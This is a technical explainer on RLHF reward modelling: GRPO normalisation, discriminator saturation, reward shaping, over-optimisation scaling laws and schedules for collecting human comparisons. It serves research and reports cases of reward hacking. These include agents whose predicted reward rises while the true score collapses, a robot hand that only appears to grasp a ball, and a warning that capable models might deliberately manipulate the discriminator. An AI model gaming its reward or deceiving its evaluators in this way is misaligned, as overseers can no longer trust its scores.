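In a group of two answers, GRPO normalizes rewards of 0.9933 and 0.9975 to −1 and +1, just as it does rewards of 5 and 6. Groups of two therefore preserve only which answer scored higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. In larger groups, the advantages depend on the relative spacing of the rewards but not on their scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example with eight answers, seven with the same reward and one slightly higher. With the sample standard deviation, the highest gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference. The signal disappears only when all the rewards are identical, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes.

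Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the problem in the weak-baseline example if the probabilities are exact, but real rewards contain noise, which the division also enlarges. Suppose the discriminator's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Early in training, true differences between answers have a standard deviation of 1, so 99 per cent of the variance in rewards comes from true differences. Later, the answers are more alike and the true differences have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so 80 per cent of the variance is noise. The division keeps the later advantages as large as the early ones, when they would otherwise be about a ninth as large, so the generator makes full-sized updates that are mostly noise.

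Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise within that group, but it does harm by giving uninformative groups as much weight as informative ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on training AI agents, derives a lower bound on the noise in the normalised gradient. The bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so it quadruples when the standard deviation halves.

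There are several ways to avoid this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, while DAPO changes which groups count. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with little variance have little influence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when a reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

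Other researchers keep the division but replace the scores with rankings. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as travel planning, where a judge model's scores could bunch between 0.8 and 0.9 as the agent improved. When they scored the same output repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different outputs. Their method compares each output with one that the agent produced without random sampling, and uses the results to seed a knockout tournament. For 16 outputs, this takes 30 matches, while comparing every pair would take 120.

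Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that training image generators on scores produced oversaturated colours with one reward model and unnaturally dark pictures with another, while the scores kept rising. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large updates. Rewarding each image with its win rate against the rest of its group improved the result on their own benchmark by 5.84 points.

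Win rates still amplify small differences. If a judge orders eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps even if the images are almost identical. A judge with a slight but consistent bias toward dark images would give the darkest one a perfect win rate. Ranking therefore helps only if the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They estimated that ranking texts by a judge model's scores was 4.5 times as noisy as having the judge compare them directly. But in direct comparisons, the judge picked the text the experts rated higher only 55 per cent of the time when the ratings differed by one point, and 56 per cent when they differed by four. The 4.5 figure is also very uncertain, because the judge's scores had almost no relation to the experts' ratings.

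Some variation in rewards would be undesirable even without random noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are good at separating good answers from bad ones but too sensitive to differences between equally good ones. The resulting differences in reward add variance without teaching the generator anything useful, so high variance helps only when it reflects differences in quality.

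### How a discriminator's scores become extreme

The discriminator can also saturate during its own training, because the Bradley-Terry loss puts no limit on the score gap for pairs that the discriminator can separate perfectly. The gap grows more and more slowly, though. If it starts at zero and follows its own gradient in small steps, it reaches 5 after about 150 units of training and 10 after about 22,000. A pair with a gap of 10 adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the discriminator then learns mainly from pairs that it still ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

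If the discriminator scores answer a 10 points above answer b and a distracted rater clicks on b, the loss is about 10 and the gradient is almost as large as it can be. A few such mistakes can therefore distort the scores of clear cases.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by assuming that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts that errors disappear as the gap grows. Half the random answers go to each side, so the prediction becomes

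P(a preferred to b) = 0.05 + 0.9 × sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

which always lies between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example of the distracted rater, the loss falls from 10 to 3 and the gradient from nearly 1 to 0.0008, so the slip has almost no effect.

Capping the predicted probability at 0.95 doesn't limit the score gap. If every rater chooses *a*, widening the gap still brings the prediction closer to 0.95 and lowers the loss. Even if only 95 per cent choose *a*, no finite gap is best, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model would settle at 2.94. Softened labels do limit the gap. If each choice counts as 0.95 for the winner and 0.05 for the loser, the ordinary model's best gap is 2.94 even when raters are unanimous.

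Christiano and colleagues instead controlled the scores by penalising large weights in the network and rescaling the rewards. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Because of the rescaling, an overall increase in the gaps between scores could not make the generator's updates larger.

### Whether high scores can be trusted

A discriminator is well calibrated if people choose an answer 73 per cent of the time when it predicts a 73 per cent chance that they will. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

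However, accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues say this is because good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, so this test alone doesn't show that high scores are miscalibrated. Their final reward model was right on 74 per cent of comparisons between answers from their early models, 70 per cent when a reward model had picked the best of several samples, and 67 per cent when the answers came from models already trained with RLHF. The scores also predicted much larger improvements during training than raters reported.

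Later tests support the same conclusion. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's predicted chance of beating the starting model with win rates from a judge model. The two agreed at first but diverged above a predicted chance of about 0.8. A chance of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, far below the gaps of 5 and 6 in the weak-baseline example. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested a judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. This judge agreed with a stronger judge's preferences on 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker generator but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a better one. Refining the criteria using four pairs of excellent answers raised the second figure to 49.2 per cent.

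Average scores can hide this problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and an equal number of incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1 among those scoring above 4. A generator trained toward the highest scores would then learn mostly from incorrect answers.

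### When saturation is useful

If the highest scores are unreliable, it makes sense to give the generator less reward for pursuing them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the raw score r with

log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. Fu and colleagues drop the logarithm and use sigmoid(r − r_ref), which is the predicted chance of beating the reference. They usually average this over ten answers from the starting model, though one works about as well. The two rewards differ mainly in how they treat poor answers:

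| Score relative to the reference | Slope of raw score | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The log-sigmoid strongly rewards improving a bad answer, but the sigmoid barely does. Both give little extra reward for raising the score of an already very good answer.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers, one that beats the reference answer 99 per cent of the time and one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies them by only 1.01, which seems more sensible for two answers that people would find hard to tell apart.

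The log-sigmoid also helps to combine goals. Suppose one answer beats its references 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's high score on one goal makes up for its low score on the other. Adding the transformed scores favours the balanced answer. If the two judgements are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good enough on both goals, and that chance is 1.8 times as high for the balanced answer.

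In the experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. The generators also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The reference had to suit the prompt. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation, because zero is an arbitrary point on the scale and a reference that is too low makes the reward saturate before the generator has learned much.

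Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with other methods on a language model with 2 billion parameters. After one pass through the training prompts, the generator trained on raw scores won 0.1 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with its starting model. The win rate was 47.6 per cent with the log-sigmoid, 60.7 per cent with an average of five reward models, and 70.8 per cent with the sigmoid. Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average gave a win rate of 0.0 per cent, perhaps because the limits rose along with the rewards.

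The raw-score run was easy to beat because it used a very weak KL penalty. In a related test, strengthening the penalty or capping the reward at 5 also prevented much of the damage. The sigmoid did little to raise the peak win rate. Its main benefit was keeping the win rate high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The sigmoid reward uses the same arithmetic as the weak-baseline example. An answer that scores 6 above the reference earns only 0.004 more reward than one that scores 5 above it, so learning nearly stops once the generator's answers reach that range. With a frozen discriminator, this usefully limits over-optimisation. If fresh comparisons keep the discriminator accurate at higher scores, it would also limit real improvements, and an opponent that improves with the generator makes more sense.

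GRPO can unintentionally undo the effect of saturation, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, this turns rewards of 0.9933 and 0.9975 into −1 and +1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), on agents that act over many steps, also finds that normalisation within a group removes the effect of limits on rewards. This may help to explain why Fu and colleagues saw smaller benefits from the sigmoid with GRPO, although they attribute the smaller benefits to GRPO's lack of a separate network for estimating value, which large rewards can destabilise. In their GRPO runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with raw rewards fell from about 68 to 52 per cent, while the sigmoid version ended near 62. With Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better, at 84 per cent against 81. To preserve the effect of saturation under GRPO, a developer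 would have to leave out the division or use the standard deviation of the whole batch.

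## Why the discriminator is retrained as the generator changes

Capping the reward limits the damage when a discriminator's high scores are unreliable. Developers can also make the scores more reliable by showing raters the outputs that now score highly and retraining the discriminator on the raters' choices. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and they also tested leaving it out.

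### The 2017 algorithm

Their system played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, so its outputs were movements instead of text. It ran three processes at once:

1. **Acting.** The generator plays the game or moves the robot. The discriminator scores each moment, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to collect a higher total.
2. **Querying.** The system cuts short clips from the latest recordings and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better one.
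3. **Fitting.** The discriminator trains on the collected comparisons and passes its new parameters to the first process.

No process waits for the others, so the generator may briefly train on an outdated discriminator.

A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to these sums. If three moments in one clip score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three in another score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the totals are 1.0 and 0.5. The model predicts that people will prefer the first clip with probability 0.62. The rater doesn't have to say which moment was good, because the discriminator can learn that from many comparisons.

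The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair. In early tests, shorter clips saved the contractors hardly any time. The discriminator learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, which Christiano and colleagues estimated would take about ten times as much human time per comparison.

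"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained the generator for its robot tasks with trust region policy optimisation, a policy gradient method that limits how much the generator can change in one step. The method relies on this limit to keep the generator trying new things, which may not be enough when the reward changes. The paper therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour, and kept all other settings at values that had worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning.

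| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Learned most games, and matched or beat training on the true score in some |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Landed upright and repeated the flip |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the movement |
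| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

The robot tasks and games had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure its progress. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the discriminator also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human raters had a similar effect in the racing game Enduro, where they favoured any progress towards overtaking. But in Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run.

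### What happens when the comparisons stop

Christiano and colleagues also trained the system on comparisons collected only at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

A likely explanation is that the agent missed most balls in Pong early in training, so the early clips showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. These clips gave the discriminator little chance to learn that winning a point is good, and people had stopped comparing the agent's clips by the time it could return every ball.

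Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a stricter test. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. A program with access to the game's score usually made the comparisons in place of a human rater. They then froze the discriminator from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

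The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their discriminators, even though its task might seem easier because its discriminator had already finished learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the true score collapsed.

Unlike the discriminator in the Pong experiment, these frozen discriminators had learned from comparisons of skilled play. The new agents still found errors in them, presumably by trying things the earlier agents had not. The comparisons therefore have to include outputs from the generator currently in training, in addition to good outputs.

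If raters keep comparing clips, they can mark down an exploit once it appears often enough. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the discriminator was frozen. When comparisons continued, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong.

### How over-optimisation grows

Language tasks have no true score to check against, and measuring people's preferences accurately at many points in training would be expensive. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller discriminators, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, then froze each one and optimised a generator against it.

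One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A discriminator with 12 million parameters chose the best of several answers. From 10 answers it chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers it chose a sentence about a tornado. The discriminator scored this at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. With more answers to choose from, the discriminator was more likely to meet one that it badly overrated. (From 30,000 answers it chose one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for people too.)

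Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

and for choosing the best of n answers,

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The starting generator has a gold score of 0. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the discriminator's errors reduce them. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for discriminators of every size, while β was smaller for larger ones.

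If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score in the reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1. This gives d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 and a gold score of 0.90. By d = 12, the gold score has fallen to 0.04 and nearly all the improvement is gone. The discriminator's own score generally keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, the first of which is ordinary noise. Suppose a discriminator's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average can be expected to be only 2 better than average. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this noise can make the gains in quality smaller than the rise in score, but it can't make the gold score fall.

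The other cause is that the generator moves away from the outputs the discriminator trained on. If longer answers were always better in the original comparisons, the discriminator may learn that length is good without limit, and the generator will write longer and longer answers. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts for most of the β term.

Retraining should help with this second cause. Gao and colleagues did not test it, but they worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new discriminator for each. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The result is

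gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The extra gain from retraining is β × d × log k. In the example, four rounds give these scores:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Frozen discriminator | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 | 2.89 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.04 | 3.36 |

Each round returns the generator to the steep early part of the curve. A distance of 12 becomes four stretches of 3, each of which adds 0.84. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it would then imply unlimited improvement, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the discriminator becomes more accurate as comparisons accumulate, or that better answers are harder to judge.

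These curves don't show that a GAN would fail in the same way, because a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's newest images, whereas Gao and colleagues' discriminators learned only from outputs of the starting generator. A GAN is closer to the case with many rounds, where the errors behind β should be smaller. Mode collapse in GANs seems to be largely a separate problem.

Removing the discriminator doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, and found that the same curve fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation either, and may have made it worse.

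### Retraining over several rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this retraining loop over four rounds. In each round, the current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a simulated rater compared them, and a new discriminator was trained on the results. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the generator, 70 or 160 million in the discriminators and 7 billion in the simulated rater.

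In the first round, the simulated rater's scores fell below the starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at large divergences, as long as the generator restarted from its original version in each round. This held even when the discriminator trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the improvement must have come largely from using the outputs of a more recent generator.

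Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, but most of the benefit probably came from having four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new comparisons without increasing the total, the result was only slightly better than using the newest ones alone. This is weak evidence that a discriminator needs old comparisons to avoid forgetting old failures.

They also tried keeping the old discriminators instead of the old comparisons. Averaging the discriminators' scores or parameters was no better than using the newest discriminator, at least with the smaller models. With discriminators of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the comparisons.

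The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The results depended heavily on which version of the generator each round started from. Restarting from the original version each time was safest. When training continued from the latest version, the generator over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become too uniform. A better discriminator can stop rewarding a bad pattern, but such a generator may no longer produce the alternatives that a policy gradient needs to correct it. Restarting from a blend of earlier versions brought steady improvement but did not rescue the worst runs.

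### Collecting more comparisons in advance

A developer could also spend the whole budget on a larger first batch of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much this helps with more recent models. Their simulated rater was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. They trained discriminators based on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons.

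They also proved a limit on the improvement that any method can get from M comparisons chosen in advance:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, so the generator can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

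With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 37 per cent. The formula also suggests that a developer should let the generator drift only as far as K grows in step with log M. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies an increase of only about 0.7 in the KL divergence.

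The experiments showed the same slow growth. For the smallest discriminator, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which fits better. A straight line in M explained only 57.1 per cent. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the simulated rater's choices.

The proof treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other. So it leaves out the main appeal of the oversight loop, which is that a generator can learn something general from one batch of comparisons and produce better answers for the next. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. They also selected or reweighted answers from an existing generator rather than training any. Their results show that a larger first batch has sharply diminishing returns, but not how much better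 several smaller batches would be.

### A loop that did not help

Fresh ratings don't guarantee a better generator. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the writer Gwern Branwen's attempt to improve a music generator between November 2019 and January 2020. The generator and discriminator were both small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and worked with Irish folk tunes written as text. Branwen collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds, listening to roughly ten seconds of each tune.

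In a blind test, the trained generator's tunes won 93 of 210 comparisons with the original generator's, or 44 per cent. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no change or a slight decline. Branwen thought, however, that the trained generator repeated itself less.

The discriminator gave high scores to tunes that repeated the same few notes, so Branwen compiled a long list of such patterns for a program to mark automatically as losers. These losses went into the training data, but the discriminator apparently never learned the general rule that endless repetition is bad. A new comparison corrects more than one exploit only if the discriminator can generalise from it.

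Branwen mainly suspected a shortage of ratings, since some of OpenAI's earlier language tasks had needed up to 60,000. Each round added only about 320 on average. Gao and colleagues later found that their discriminators did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If the same threshold applied here, the generator would have learned almost nothing useful in the first six rounds. Branwen also lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.15 to 0.02 because the original setting seemed to prevent exploration. The lower weight would have given the generator more room to exploit a poor discriminator between rounds.

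### The case against retraining

A changing reward can destabilise training. Suppose a retrained discriminator raises all its scores by 3 points. Its predicted preferences stay the same, but a baseline learned from the old scores makes every output look 3 points better than expected. Until the baseline catches up, the policy gradient will reinforce whatever the generator produces. Christiano and colleagues found that training with a learned reward was less stable than training with the true one, although the average results were similar.

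Rescaling the scores removes much of this problem. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled them every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, because their method was very sensitive to the size of the rewards. Their agents also learned from recordings of earlier play, which were stored without rewards so that the latest discriminator could score them again. Neither measure helps when retraining changes which outputs score highest, but in that case the generator is supposed to change what it produces.

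Retraining can also bring back old failures. If raters eliminate an exploit in the second round, it may be absent from the third round's clips, and a discriminator trained only on those clips would have no examples from which to learn to penalise it. Ibarz and colleagues guarded against this by keeping every comparison, but the training set then grows with each round, and old comparisons can come to outweigh new ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons for their Atari games.

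The strongest objection to retraining is that it needs thousands of new comparisons, whereas a developer who keeps the discriminator frozen can use a KL penalty or stop training early without them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, these two methods had much the same effect. A stronger penalty made the generator stop sooner on the same curve, without raising the gold score at any given distance, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. In the worked example, stopping at the right moment would give a gold score of 0.90, while four rounds of retraining could in theory reach 3.36.

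Early stopping still requires some human judgement, because the discriminator's score doesn't show when the generator's output is best, but it requires far less than retraining does. A hundred comparisons between the current generator and the original give a win rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious decline. If the developer wants only a modest improvement, a frozen discriminator with occasional checks of this kind may be the better choice. Retraining becomes worthwhile when the developer wants more improvement than the first batch of comparisons can support.

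### Mistakes that raters share

New comparisons make the discriminator better at predicting what raters choose, but raters don't always choose what helps them. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

Well-meaning raters can mislead a generator too. Ibarz and colleagues found that human raters favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The raters meant to encourage exploration, but their preferences trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human comparisons gave clearly worse results than simulated ones, even though raters kept comparing clips throughout training.

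The problem may get worse as generators become more capable. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the discriminator, which theirs could not. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), they warned that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and called RLHF a temporary fix. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

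## Which outputs people are asked to compare, and when

Fresh comparisons keep a discriminator accurate, but developers have to pay people to make them, a cost Christiano described in *Efficient feedback*. In image classification, people can label a set of photographs once, and researchers can then train any number of models on it. Ratings of a generator's answers are harder to reuse because they apply only to the answers that one system gave. A new system gives different answers, and so does the same system after more training, so developers keep needing new ratings.

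Christiano hoped to reduce the need for human ratings by training an evaluator to predict them, asking people only about the most informative cases, and learning from unrated data. The evaluator became the discriminator of the 2017 system. Unrated data now help mainly through pretraining, since most discriminators start as language models already trained on a great deal of text. Choosing the most informative cases is called active learning, and researchers still disagree about which comparisons to choose and whether choosing them is worth the effort.

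### One batch of ratings for a whole training run

A developer can also collect one batch of ratings and use it for many updates. Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017), in *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, did this with a GAN that produced small pictures of mountains and coasts. They wanted pictures that people would respond to well, for instance as web page backgrounds. Their budget allowed for 1,000 pictures, each viewed 1,000 times, and a picture's score was its rate of favourable responses. An image classifier learned to predict these scores. The researchers then froze the classifier and trained the generator against it for 50,000 updates without collecting more ratings.

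Lampinen and colleagues could pass gradients back through the predictor because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, which is impossible with words. This makes fuller use of each rating but risks fitting the predictor's mistakes more closely. The GAN's ordinary discriminator kept training at the same time, which kept the pictures looking like landscapes. They kept the predictor and discriminator separate because the predicted scores would have drifted in a network that kept changing without new ratings to correct it.

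In the test, a program, rather than people, scored the pictures, using either the amount of some colour in a picture or the activity of units in another image network. The generator improved on most of these scores, though less on those that depended on complex features, and its pictures became less varied. The generator improved more when the original pictures' scores were more spread out, which fits Razin and colleagues' later finding about reward variance.

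After a second batch of scores, every generator with a goal based on simple features improved again, but by less than the first time. Many of those with goals based on the image network's last layer got worse. One batch can evidently get a generator much of the way to a simple goal, but most human preferences are much harder to learn than a preference for blue.

### Four schedules for collecting comparisons

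Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much a developer can save by updating more often and choosing the questions. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The comparisons came in batches of 64, and the researchers tried four schedules:

| Schedule | Answers in each comparison | When the two networks train |
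|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting generator | Once, after the last comparison |
| Periodic | Two from the latest generator, which changes every 400 batches | From scratch every 400 batches, on all comparisons so far |
| Online | Two at random from 16 by the current generator | A little after every batch |
| Information-directed | The two from those 16 whose comparison should teach the discriminator most | A little after every batch |

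Many developers use the offline schedule, which is a single pass through the oversight loop. The periodic schedule starts a new pass every 25,600 comparisons, or about eight passes for 200,000 prompts. Shorter periods give better results but require more retraining, and the added computation soon becomes a burden. The online schedule avoids this by adjusting the existing networks instead of starting again.

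### What one batch changes

In the online schedule, the discriminator takes an ordinary Bradley-Terry training step after each batch. The generator then learns from the discriminator's predictions, not directly from the rater's choices. For an answer *a* and a rival *b* to the same prompt, its update is proportional to

(P(a preferred to b) − ½ + ε) × the gradient of log π(a)

Without the small number ε, the signal is P − ½, which is half of Christiano's C(a, b). The rule is very close to the one he proposed a decade earlier, with a learned discriminator making the comparison. If the discriminator puts the chance that *a* beats *b* at 0.73, *a* gets a signal of +0.23 and, with the pair reversed, *b* gets −0.23. Both answers come from the current generator and tend to be similar in quality, so the signal avoids the saturation that a weak fixed opponent causes.

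The update also penalises drift from an "anchor", a running average of the generator's recent parameters. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which ties the generator to its starting model, the anchor follows the generator as it changes, so it limits the speed of change more than the total distance.

The generator also trains on many pairs that no rater sees. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, it writes 16 answers, and the rater compares two of them. The generator trains on that pair and on the pair made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. It then answers 64 new prompts without consulting the rater, and for each one it trains on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest and the second highest against the second lowest. The rater's 64 choices therefore guide updates on 256 pairs, which is one way of learning from unrated data, as Christiano had hoped.

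Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. If ε were 0.02, the signals in the example would become +0.25 and −0.21. Their method gave better results than stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate.

They don't explain why the nudge works. If the generator sampled answers exactly in proportion to their probabilities, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does no harm. But when generating answers for comparison, it samples each token from only the five most likely. The nudge may therefore keep probability on plausible tokens when lowering the probability of bad answers would otherwise shift it to implausible ones.

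Asghari and colleagues also trained the generator directly on the comparisons, without a discriminator. Their best result this way was somewhat better than offline training but well short of the online method.

### Picking two answers out of sixteen

The information-directed schedule adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the discriminator, which increases the discriminator's size by less than 5 per cent. Each member combines a part that learns from the comparisons with a random part that never changes. The random parts make the members disagree about an answer until training on comparisons brings them into agreement.

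Sixteen answers form 120 pairs. For each pair, the ensemble gives 100 estimates of the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and the system sends the rater the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. The variance is zero when all the members agree, whether they predict 0.95 or 0.5. If half the members predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice is evidence about which half is right.

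One prompt asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of outputs with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so nobody needs to compare them. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

### A tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

With this schedule, the generator needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach the same win rate against its starting version as it reached with 200,000 comparisons offline. Over-optimisation late in training can't explain the difference, because the researchers saved versions of the offline generator during training and kept the best one. The tenfold reduction comes from the online updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs together. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of it, because the online schedule, which picks pairs at random,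 also did much better than offline training.

No person made any of these choices either. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored the two answers, and a random draw then picked a winner with the Bradley-Terry probability. This simulated rater therefore made exactly the kind of random errors that the discriminator assumes, and its scoring did not change with fatigue or over time, as a person's might. It also determined the final win rates, so a generator that had learned to exploit its scoring mistakes would have had a higher win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that Gemini 1.5 Pro is so much larger than Gemma that its choices should be complex enough to stand in for people's.

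Their most striking figure is a projection. They fitted the offline results and the information-directed results with curves of the form

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b)

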